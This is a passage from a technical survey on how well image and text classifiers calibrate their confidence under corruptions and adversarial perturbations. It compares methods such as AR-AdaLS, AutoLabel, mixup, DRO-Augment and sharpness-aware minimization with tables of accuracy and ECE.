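| Ensemble of AR-AdaLS networks | 5.5 | 5.1 |
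| AR-AdaLS applied to the ensemble's average | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Sorting the images into groups clearly helped, since adaptive smoothing without groups did little better than ordinary label smoothing. On CIFAR-10-C, one AR-AdaLS network was as well calibrated as an ensemble of five ordinary networks. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary ensemble was better calibrated, and averaging separately trained AR-AdaLS networks raised their ECE from 4.2% to 5.1%. As with mixup, averaging can overcorrect networks already trained on soft labels. Calculating the gap between confidence and accuracy from the ensemble's average prediction avoids this.

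AR-AdaLS lowered the ECE of a Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images from 2.5% to 0.6%, so the gain does not seem to come from making networks underconfident on clean images. Qin and colleagues argue that easily attacked training images are often outliers, so the network learns to be less confident on unusual inputs. Consistent with this, AR-AdaLS also separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images better than label smoothing did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.885 compared with 0.832.

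On CIFAR-100-C, however, the method lowered ECE from 18.2% to 14.2%, about the same as scaling with a single temperature fitted on clean data (14.0%). Repeating the attacks during training gave a more exact ranking and an ECE of 13.2%, but took much more computation. Qin and colleagues did not include temperature scaling in the comparison on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

### AutoLabel: softer labels for larger changes

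A 100% label can be too confident for an altered image whose class has become hard to recognize. In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose AutoLabel, which learns a separate label confidence for each size of change. It differs from AR-AdaLS mainly in sorting altered images by how far they are from the original, rather than sorting originals by how easy they are to attack.

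AutoLabel divides the changes into ranges of similar size. After each pass through the training data, it applies changes from range $n$ to the validation images and updates the label confidence for that range:

$$q_n \leftarrow q_n - \alpha\cdot\text{ECE}_n\cdot\text{sign}(\text{conf}_n-\text{acc}_n).$$

AutoLabel softens the labels if the network's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy on validation images with a certain size of change, and hardens them if its confidence is below its accuracy. It changes the label confidence $q_n$ by $\alpha$ times the ECE on those images, then keeps $q_n$ between the accuracy on them and 1. For example, if the network has a mean confidence of 90%, an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of 0.12, the label confidence drops by 6 points with $\alpha = 0.5$.

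Unlike AR-AdaLS, this rule can keep moving the label confidence up and down around the right value. A network can be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, so its ECE may stay well above zero even when its mean confidence matches its accuracy.

For adversarial training, AutoLabel draws $\epsilon$ at random up to a maximum and uses ten ranges. Qin and colleagues set the maximum at 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 3 of the usual 255 brightness levels. They chose such weak attacks because stronger ones reduce accuracy on clean images more.

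### Calibration after weak adversarial training

The table gives results for a Wide ResNet in percent, with clean images before the slash and corrupted images after it. "Varied attack strength" means drawing $\epsilon$ at random but keeping 100% labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 / 76.0 | 2.6 / 15.8 | 79.5 / 52.0 | 6.1 / 17.6 |
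| Adversarial | 93.6 / 83.9 | 3.7 / 10.5 | 71.5 / 58.1 | 8.0 / 13.5 |
| Adversarial, varied attack strength | 94.3 / 84.5 | 3.4 / 10.0 | 74.6 / 59.6 | 7.0 / 12.9 |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 93.1 / 83.5 | 2.1 / 7.9 | 71.7 / 57.9 | 4.4 / 6.7 |
| Adversarial, AutoLabel | 94.6 / 83.6 | 2.0 / 6.5 | 75.8 / 59.9 | 3.7 / 6.2 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial | 93.2 / 68.9 | 2.4 / 9.9 | 74.8 / 49.8 | 7.9 / 16.1 |

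Adversarial training with full-confidence labels seems to improve calibration under corruption mainly by preventing mistakes. Between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by 19.6 points and its ECE rose by 13.2. With adversarial training, accuracy fell by 9.7 points and ECE rose by 6.8. In both cases, ECE rose by about 0.7 points for each point of accuracy lost.

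Label smoothing then cut the ECE on clean images from 3.7% to 2.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 8.0% to 4.4% for CIFAR-100. Since smoothing lowers confidence, the adversarially trained network must have been mostly overconfident, contrary to what one would expect from the simple classifier. This is plausible because the attacks were weak and the network can memorize.

Plain label smoothing provides most of the calibration gain. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered the ECE of adversarial training from 13.5% to 6.7%, while AutoLabel lowered it to 6.2%. AutoLabel's advantage over label smoothing was larger on CIFAR-10-C, at 1.4 points. AutoLabel was also 4.1 points more accurate than label smoothing on clean CIFAR-100 images. Much of that difference probably comes from varying the attack strength, which added 3.1 points to the accuracy of adversarial training with the labels unchanged.

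These figures do not show whether AutoLabel makes confidence follow accuracy more closely or just lowers confidence by a fixed amount. On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training left the network about 3.7 points overconfident. An ECE of 2.0% with AutoLabel could mean 2 points of overconfidence or 2 points of underconfidence, so confidence may have dropped by about 2 to 6 points. A uniform drop in that range could explain the 4.0-point fall in ECE on corrupted images.

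Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, an earlier method, softens labels by a fixed formula. The label is already almost uniform over the classes at half the maximum perturbation. Qin and colleagues argue that uniform labels discard information about the class. The method was less accurate than ordinary training on both corrupted test sets, and its ECE on CIFAR-100-C was still 16.1%.

AutoLabel also limited the loss of accuracy when training used much stronger attacks. With a maximum attack strength of 0.1, adversarial training at a fixed strength reached 61.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 42.6% on images attacked at a strength of 0.03. Varying the strength raised these figures to 81.4% and 43.0%, and AutoLabel raised them to 85.2% and 48.5%. This test did not measure calibration.

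### AutoLabel with random augmentation

Qin and colleagues also applied AutoLabel to AugMix and to RandAug, which alters each image with one random operation. They used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The figures are again percentages for clean and corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAug | 82.0 / 63.0 | 4.1 / 13.0 | 76.9 / 43.4 | 2.0 / 6.4 |
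| RandAug, label smoothing | 82.2 / 63.6 | 2.4 / 8.2 | 76.9 / 43.5 | 1.2 / 5.5 |
| RandAug, AutoLabel | 82.7 / 64.8 | 1.9 / 5.6 | 76.9 / 43.9 | 1.0 / 5.1 |
| AugMix | 81.1 / 64.3 | 4.5 / 10.9 | 75.9 / 46.1 | 1.5 / 4.9 |
| AugMix, label smoothing | 81.3 / 64.6 | 2.6 / 6.5 | 76.0 / 46.3 | 1.5 / 4.6 |
| AugMix, AutoLabel | 81.9 / 65.5 | 1.8 / 4.2 | 76.4 / 46.5 | 1.4 / 4.2 |

AutoLabel had the lowest ECE in every comparison, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. When Qin and colleagues trained on only part of the ImageNet images, calibration with 100% labels became much worse and AutoLabel helped more. Softer labels therefore seem most useful when there is too little data to keep the network from overfitting.

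With full-confidence labels, AugMix became steadily worse calibrated as the corruptions grew more severe, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This looks like a contradiction of Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that calibration error stayed nearly steady on ImageNet-C, but the two set-ups differ:

- Hendrycks and colleagues blended three chains of operations. Qin and colleagues used one chain, because it gave higher accuracy.
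- The original AugMix varies the strength of each operation, whereas the later version keeps it fixed and adds a colour operation that the original leaves out.
- The original adds the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss. Qin and colleagues describe training only with the ordinary classification loss.
- The steady result came from AugMix combined with ensembles, and the later one from single networks.
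- Hendrycks and colleagues measured RMS calibration error and not ECE.

The later result is therefore compatible with the original claim. It shows that random blends alone do not keep calibration steady, which fits the PixMix tests of AugMix without the consistency loss. Even with that loss, AugMix may not keep calibration steady on CIFAR-100. In Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis's tests, which included the loss, AugMix's calibration error was more than three times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones.

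### Strong attacks and underconfidence

Networks trained against stronger attacks tend to have the opposite fault on clean images. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) measured calibration before and after attacks that change a network's confidence but not its predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. The table gives the ECE in percent, calculated with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The attacks change pixels by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on ImageNet.

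| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Raises confidence | 5.2 | 11.9 | 23.7 | 0.9 |
| Lowers confidence | 11.9 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 13.5 |
| Lowers the true class's probability | 18.8 | 23.5 | 47.2 | 11.6 |

Without an attack, the adversarially trained networks had much higher calibration errors than the ordinary ones. Raising their confidence reduced the error from 20.7% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0% to 0.9% on ImageNet, so they must have been underconfident. But attacks could raise their calibration error by less. On ImageNet, the worst attack of this size raised the ordinary network's ECE to 47.2% and the adversarially trained network's to only 13.5%.

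The strength of the training attacks probably explains much of the difference from Qin and colleagues' overconfident networks, but the network designs and training settings also differ. Strong attacks may also explain why the adversarially trained networks in Hendrycks and colleagues' AugMix experiments had almost the same calibration error on clean and corrupted images. Those networks misclassified 17% of the clean images, compared with 6% for the networks Qin and colleagues trained against weak attacks, which suggests that the AugMix networks faced stronger attacks. If so, the corruptions could have partly cancelled the networks' underconfidence.

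AutoLabel cannot correct a network that is underconfident even when trained on full-confidence labels, because it cannot raise a label above 100%. Scaling the network's outputs with a temperature below 1 could correct it. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) propose changing the training data instead. They search for small input changes that expose underconfidence, and train on the changed inputs together with ordinary adversarial examples.

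### Less overconfident does not mean better calibrated

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of confidence in adversarially trained networks. It compares 71 such networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones, so their confidence was useless for spotting mistakes. On clean and corrupted images, confidence was about equally useful for spotting mistakes in both kinds of network.

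Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, not as confidence above accuracy. A classifier that assigns 95% confidence to every image and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.95 on this measure. A network can therefore improve its score just by lowering all its confidences. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

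Their calibration errors are hard to interpret. They report a mean ECE of 0.67 for ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. An overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually misclassify only about 5% of clean images, so 0.67 cannot be ECE as usually defined if these networks are overconfident. The comparison is also uneven because some of the adversarially trained networks used extra training data, while none of the ordinary ones did.

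Whether adversarial training seems to improve calibration depends heavily on which ordinary networks it is compared with. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers that shares its title with the satellite-image paper, reproduced the benefit with a few networks like those in the 2022 study. The average ECE was 0.27 for ordinary networks and 0.09 for adversarially trained ones. Across a broad and diverse set of networks, however, adversarial training made calibration worse. Emde and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network had an ECE of only 0.037, far below the 0.27 average for ordinary networks in the smaller comparison.

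### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed with text classifiers that extreme confidence can make a network seem more robust than it is. Attacks on text replace words or characters and keep the replacements that most reduce the network's confidence in its prediction. If that confidence hardly changes, the search can't use it to choose replacements.

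With two classes, a score difference $s$ and a temperature $T$, the confidence is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s/T})$, and it changes with $s$ at a rate of $p(1-p)/T$. For $s = 3.5$ and $T = 1$, the confidence is 97% and the rate is 0.028. At $T = 0.1$, the rate falls below $10^{-14}$. At $T = 1000$, the confidence is almost exactly 50% and the rate is 0.00025. Neither temperature changes the predicted class, so the network still misclassifies every text it misclassified before.

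Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a language model they trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. DDi, an adversarial training method, made the network almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. The table gives accuracy in percent. TextFooler replaces words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. In the rescaled rows, the attacker corrects the temperature of a copy of the network, uses the copy to search for damaging texts, and tries those texts on the original.

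| Network | No attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, made extremely overconfident | 89.0 | 54.4 | 65.6 |
| The same, attacker rescales | 89.0 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.9 | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| The same, attacker rescales | 87.9 | 18.4 | 22.9 |

Rescaling removed nearly all of DDi's apparent gain in robustness. Raina and colleagues traced the extreme confidence to a step that normalizes the gradients during training, and adding this step to other methods had the same effect. Extreme underconfidence also made models look more robust than they were, but by a smaller amount. Fitting a temperature to clean text did not reveal this false gain, but searching directly for the temperature that made attacks most successful did.

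Applying temperature during training can also produce real robustness. When Raina and colleagues trained with a temperature of 200, the network had to learn much larger score differences between classes. After rescaling, its accuracy was 26.8% against TextFooler and 35.2% against DeepWordBug, compared with 18.8% and 21.1% for a similar network trained at the usual temperature. They recommend rescaling in every robustness evaluation.

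### Certified bounds on calibration error

Testing a network against known attacks cannot rule out a worse attack. Emde and colleagues therefore calculate how bad calibration could become under any change to the images up to a given size. They start with Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and averages the network's predictions. For many images, this guarantees with very high probability that no change within a radius $R$ alters the predicted class or moves the confidence outside a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$.

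The worst Brier score then has a simple formula. An attacker does the most damage by lowering the confidence of right predictions as far as possible and raising that of wrong ones:

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\Bigr].$$

Suppose a network makes one right prediction at 80% confidence and one wrong prediction at 60%, and an attack can move each confidence by 10 points. The Brier score is 0.20 without an attack and at most 0.29 with one.

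ECE is harder to bound because it depends on which predictions share a bin. If right and wrong predictions in a bin all have 80% confidence, raising the confidence of one group and lowering that of the other may leave the bin's average unchanged. Raising both would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy if the bin is already overconfident. An attacker can also move predictions between bins. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem, assigning each prediction to a bin and choosing a confidence within its certified limits. Their solver is approximate and may miss the worst combination, so it estimates the worst-case ECE but doesn't give a strict guarantee.

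*Adversarial calibration training* fine-tunes an adversarially trained network on inputs perturbed to maximize its calibration error or Brier score, instead of its classification loss. The table gives the estimated worst-case ECE (%) on CIFAR-10 for networks whose certified accuracy is close to the best at each radius.

| Training | $R = 0.05$ | $R = 0.2$ | $R = 0.5$ | $R = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
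| Adversarial | 10.9 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| Calibration attacks, Brier score | 10.0 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 52.1 |
| Calibration attacks, ECE | 10.1 | 27.2 | 42.2 | 47.1 |

The improvement was about one point or less at the two smaller radii and up to 9 points at the larger ones, where the remaining worst-case errors are still too large for the confidences to be of much use. On ImageNet, the method made a difference of only 1 to 2 points. The certificates also cover only small changes, so they provide little information about fog or heavy blur, which can change an image by much more.

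### Vision-language models and stated confidence

Adversarial attacks can make a network more confident as well as less accurate. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found this in CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with short descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog". They ran three strong attacks on 16 data sets. On most of the data sets, accuracy fell and the predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a few classes, although a harder input should make the model less certain.

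Their remedy, UCAT, trains CLIP's image component on attacked images and penalizes differences between its outputs for the attacked and the clean version. For each class $k$, UCAT converts the similarity $c_k$ between image and description into an amount of evidence:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{c_k+1}{\tau'}\right),$$

where $\tau'$ is a fixed temperature. The share of the evidence that a class receives is its probability, and the total measures how much evidence there is overall. Ordinary probabilities discard the total. UCAT's penalty compares both, by treating the $\alpha_k$ as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

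Averaged over the 16 data sets, the original CLIP was 64.5% accurate on clean images and 0.5% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Adversarial training without the penalty gave 43.8% and 28.7%, and UCAT gave 54.2% and 30.6%. A similar penalty on the probabilities alone raised clean accuracy only to about 45%, so keeping the total evidence mattered. In a separate test with stronger attacks, UCAT had a lower ECE than the competing methods, but this improvement on attacked images may not carry over to ordinary corruptions.

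Adversarial attacks can also worsen the calibration of language models that state their confidence in words or numbers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks raised the ECE of GPT-4 (released in 2023) in most cases. One method of eliciting confidence made the models much less overconfident before an attack, but with it, attacks caused errors more often and changed the stated confidence more.

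## Mixup combined with distributionally robust training

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels mixed in the same proportions. Light blending tends to lower the expected calibration error (ECE), but heavy blending leaves networks underconfident on clean images. On CIFAR-10, adding a penalty derived from distributionally robust optimization cut the ECE of heavily blended networks by about a third to more than half. For NoisyMix, the most robust method tested, lighter blending without the penalty reduced ECE more than adding the penalty to heavy blending did.

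### How blended labels lower confidence

Mixup draws two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and a random share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The network then trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, an image of a cat blended with an image of a dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The value of $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta distribution whose parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the blending. With $\alpha = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely, and the more visible image makes up 75% of the blend on average. With $\alpha = 0.2$, most values are close to 0 or 1, and the more visible image makes up 90% on average.

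These labels can also lower confidence on unblended images. Suppose there are two classes, and the difference between the classifier's scores for them changes linearly as an image of one class fades into an image of the other. The average loss over such blends is lowest when the classifier's confidence on the unblended images is 93% for α = 1 and 97% for α = 0.2, although it classifies all of them correctly.

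In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested whether mixup's effect on calibration depends on mixing the labels. They blended images as usual but gave each blend the full label of the more visible image. This did not improve calibration the way full mixup did.

### Why the strength of the blending matters

Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to report that mixup improves calibration. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had an ECE of 2.3% with ordinary training and 1.9% with mixup at α = 0.4. At α = 1, its ECE rose to 10% because the network became underconfident. Accuracy was about 96% at both mixup strengths. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 4.9% with ordinary training, 3.5% at α = 0.5 and 9.1% at α = 1.

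Another experiment added increasing amounts of noise to photographs from a different data set, STL-10. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, much as its accuracy did. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first, then quickly recovered as the images moved further from the training data.

Later work confirmed that mixup's calibration depends heavily on α. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence drops rapidly as α grows, and *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) describes the calibration as highly sensitive to α.

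Mixup's effect on calibration also depends on the size of the model relative to the amount of training data. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) analyses a two-class linear classifier that computes its weights by averaging the training examples. With few examples per parameter, noise makes the weights too large and the classifier overconfident. In this model, mixup multiplies the weights by about (α + 1)/(2α + 1), which is 0.86 for α = 0.2 and 0.67 for α = 1. This is equivalent to dividing the logits by a fixed temperature of about 1.2 or 1.5, which improves calibration if the classifier is overconfident but worsens it if the classifier has plenty of data and is already calibrated.

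Zhang and colleagues also prove that the benefit remains when the centres of the two classes shift, as long as they do not move too far apart. Moving the classes closer together makes the classifier more overconfident, so lower confidence still helps. In their experiments with simple fully connected networks, mixup lowered the ECE of large networks and sometimes raised that of small ones.

### Mixup in ensembles

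Mixup can leave ensembles underconfident on clean images, but Wen and colleagues also found that it lowers ECE on corrupted ones. The table gives percentages for their BatchEnsemble of four networks, with results for clean images before the slash and for corrupted images after it.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixup | 96.2 / 77.5 | 1.8 / 12.9 | 81.9 / 54.1 | 2.8 / 19.1 |
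| Mixup | 97.0 / 80.0 | 6.4 / 9.3 | 83.1 / 59.3 | 9.7 / 8.8 |
| Mixup for some classes | 96.9 / 81.1 | 1.2 / 9.7 | 83.0 / 59.7 | 2.3 / 8.9 |

The last row shows their remedy, CAMixup. After each pass through the training data, it compares the ensemble's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images of each class, then applies mixup only to the classes where the ensemble is overconfident. It applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

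CAMixup removed most of the calibration error on clean images and hardly changed it on corrupted ones. An ensemble can therefore gain from mixup under corruption without being underconfident on clean data. On CIFAR-10-C, higher accuracy may explain most of the 3.2-point fall in ECE, since accuracy rose by 3.6 points. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE fell by 10.2 points but accuracy rose by only 5.6, so confidence probably fell as well.

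CAMixup worked less well for four separately trained networks. Their ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.8% without mixup, 6.2% with mixup and 1.9% with CAMixup.

### Wasserstein DRO and its gradient penalty

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) and group DRO give some training examples more weight. Wasserstein DRO lets the examples themselves change. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one into the other. If $P_n$ is the training data and $\rho$ the largest distance allowed, the objective is

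$$\min_f \; \sup_{P:\,W_p(P,P_n)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[L(f(x),y)\bigr].$$

The exponent $p$ determines how the distances are combined. If $p$ is infinite and only the images can change, no image may move by more than $\rho$, so the method is the same as adversarial training. If $p$ is 1, only the average distance is limited, so an adversary can move a few images a long way and leave the rest unchanged.

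Finding the worst distribution for a deep network is hard, but for small $\rho$ there is a simple approximation. Let $g_i$ be the norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to image $i$. Moving the image a short distance $d$ can raise its loss by about $g_i d$, and the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i + \rho\,\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

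Suppose two images have gradient norms of 1 and 3, and $\rho$ is 0.1. If each image can move by up to 0.1, the adversary can raise the mean loss by 0.2, which is the penalty for $q = 1$. If only the average distance is limited to 0.1, the adversary does best to move just the second image, by 0.2. This raises the mean loss by 0.3, which is the penalty for infinite $q$. MaxUp's penalty has the same form as the one for $q = 1$.

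### DRO-Augment on CIFAR

In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu, Jin and colleagues add this penalty to training on blended images in a method called DRO-Augment. They test it with mixup and two variants. Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal signals instead of the pixels. NoisyMix adds random noise to the blends and also uses AugMix copies with a consistency loss.

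The table gives percentages for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with α = 1 for mixup and NoisyMix and α = 2 for Manifold Mixup.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7 | 75.5 | 3.34 | 17.56 |
| Mixup | 95.6 | 79.3 | 14.03 | 12.44 |
| Mixup with penalty | 96.0 | 80.8 | 7.54 | 7.25 |
| Manifold Mixup | 95.8 | 78.7 | 17.44 | 15.11 |
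| Manifold Mixup with penalty | 95.9 | 78.0 | 9.44 | 10.68 |
| NoisyMix | 95.6 | 91.5 | 20.23 | 20.76 |
| NoisyMix with penalty | 95.7 | 91.7 | 8.49 | 7.77 |

The penalty lowered ECE in every case and barely changed accuracy. Ordinary training still had the lowest ECE on clean images. On CIFAR-100-C, the penalty reduced ECE from 11.6% to 9.8% for mixup and from 21.9% to 13.0% for NoisyMix. Ordinary training had an ECE of 27.0% there. The penalty also lowered the ECE of a small Wide ResNet in all six comparisons on corrupted images.

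NoisyMix's high ECE comes mostly from underconfidence. The network misclassified only 4.4% of the clean images, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.4 of the 20.2 points. If the network was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 75% on clean images and 71% on corrupted ones. In that case, confidence was already about 20 points too low on clean images, and it fell slightly more than accuracy did on corrupted ones. A temperature below 1 might correct much of this, but the comparison does not include temperature scaling.

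This result contrasts with the paper that introduced the method. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) describes it as well calibrated based on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. Even NoisyMix classifies only 46% of those images correctly, so the drop in accuracy under this shift may have offset its underconfidence.

### Lighter blending as an alternative

Hu and colleagues also varied the strength of the blending in a separate set of training runs with a small, fixed penalty. The table gives ECE in percent for clean and corrupted images.

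| Method and data | α = 0.2 | α = 0.2, penalty | α = 1 | α = 1, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 / 10.1 | 1.1 / 11.0 | 14.7 / 12.6 | 6.0 / 7.5 |
| Mixup, CIFAR-100 | 3.5 / 8.5 | 1.4 / 10.7 | 15.0 / 11.7 | 8.3 / 9.2 |
| NoisyMix, CIFAR-10 | 4.5 / 4.2 | 1.7 / 2.7 | 20.4 / 21.2 | 11.1 / 10.7 |
| NoisyMix, CIFAR-100 | 5.0 / 4.1 | 2.0 / 5.7 | 23.6 / 21.7 | 16.2 / 14.0 |

For NoisyMix, lighter blending (α = 0.2) improved calibration far more than adding the penalty at α = 1. Accuracy stayed at 91.5% on CIFAR-10-C and fell by about two points on CIFAR-100-C. Lighter blending therefore removes much of the trade-off that Hu and colleagues describe between corruption robustness and calibration, at least for NoisyMix. Its advantage is less clear for plain mixup, because heavy blending with the penalty gave lower ECE and higher accuracy than light blending on CIFAR-10-C.

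### Why a worst-case penalty might raise confidence

A worst-case penalty reduced mixup's underconfidence for NoisyMix at α = 1, even though CVaR pushes networks towards underconfidence. Given the accuracy and ECE in the main comparison, mean confidence on clean images must have been at most 84% without the penalty and at least 87% with it.

The experiments do not explain this, but the form of the penalty suggests a reason. Take the earlier example of inputs that look alike and are positive 80% of the time. Unlike CVaR, the gradient penalty does not give the negative examples extra weight. If $p$ is the predicted probability of a positive label and $s$ measures how steeply the scores change around the input, the gradient norm is $(1-p)s$ for a positive example and $ps$ for a negative one. With $q = 1$, the case that Hu and colleagues analyse in theory, the average is

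$$0.8(1-p)s + 0.2\,ps = (0.8 - 0.6p)\,s.$$

This gets smaller as $p$ rises, so for a given steepness the penalty favours higher confidence. With $q = 2$ the penalty is smallest at $p = 0.8$, the true probability, and with infinite $q$ it is smallest at $p = 0.5$, the value CVaR also leads to in the extreme case. As with MaxUp, the network can also reduce the penalty by making $s$ smaller, which tends to limit confidence. Whether confidence rises or falls therefore depends on $q$ and on whether training reduces the penalty by changing $p$ or by shrinking $s$.

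The results at α = 0.2 fit the idea that the penalty raises confidence. The penalty lowered ECE on clean images in all four comparisons but raised it on corrupted images in three of them. Higher confidence would have this effect on networks that are underconfident on clean images and overconfident on corrupted ones.

Hu and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty fifty-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.005, and ECE hardly changed. For mixup on CIFAR-10-C, it stayed between 6.8% and 7.9%, compared with 12.4% without the penalty. If the penalty caused the improvement, its weight should matter more, so some other difference between the training runs may have contributed.

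The experiments do not include a network trained with the penalty but without mixup, which would help to separate these explanations. They also use a single random seed, two data sets of small images and two small convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues point out that different corruptions of the test images can lower accuracy by very different amounts at the same severity level, with gaps of over 40 points in extreme cases. A network may therefore be underconfident on some corruptions and overconfident on others, which an average ECE does not reveal.

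### Sharpness-aware minimization

*Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) guards against the worst small change to the network's weights instead of its inputs:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\varepsilon).$$

Each training step has two parts:

1. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss on the current batch fastest.
2. Compute the gradient there, return to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

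Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that this discourages extreme confidence, much as focal loss does. Moving the weights lowers the probability of the correct class, so the loss stays noticeable even for examples the network already classifies confidently. They trained three networks on ImageNet and tested them on three of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over the five severities.

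| Network | Training | Clean | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 3.4 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| | SAM | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| ViT-S/32 | ordinary | 9.1 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 19.6 |
| | SAM | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | ordinary | 9.7 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 18.6 |
| | SAM | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

SAM lowered ECE on clean images as well as corrupted ones. Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement under corruption. On impulse noise, the ResNet-50's ECE fell by 10.4 points while its accuracy rose by 2.9 points. A variant called CSAM, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, had an even lower ECE than SAM in all nine comparisons on corrupted images.

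With ordinary training, the two vision transformers were worse calibrated than the ResNet, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues had found. Tan and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain the conflicting results, because they trained all their networks from scratch. With SAM, the calibration gap nearly disappeared on clean images.

Temperature scaling might achieve some of the same benefit with less computation, since SAM computes two gradients per step. On clean images, temperature scaling lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's ECE from 3.4% to 1.8%, close to SAM's 1.5%. Tan and colleagues did not report the same comparison on corrupted images, where a temperature fitted on clean data usually works less well.

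## Learning when to trust a fixed classifier from its worst perturbations

A classifier that is badly calibrated on some inputs can still be useful if it reports no confidence for them. Fisch and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a small second network, the *selector*, to identify inputs on which the classifier's confidence is unreliable. Calibration error on the inputs the selector accepted was 18% to 25% lower than with simpler rules, such as rejecting the least confident predictions. Most of this benefit came from training the selector on perturbed data, and concentrating on the worst perturbations added little.

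### Selective calibration

Ordinary selective classification lets a classifier abstain so that it makes fewer mistakes. In *selective calibration*, a selector instead rejects predictions so that confidence matches accuracy on the rest. It can accept a prediction at 60% confidence if 60% of similar predictions are right, but it should reject one at 95% confidence if only 80% of similar predictions are right.

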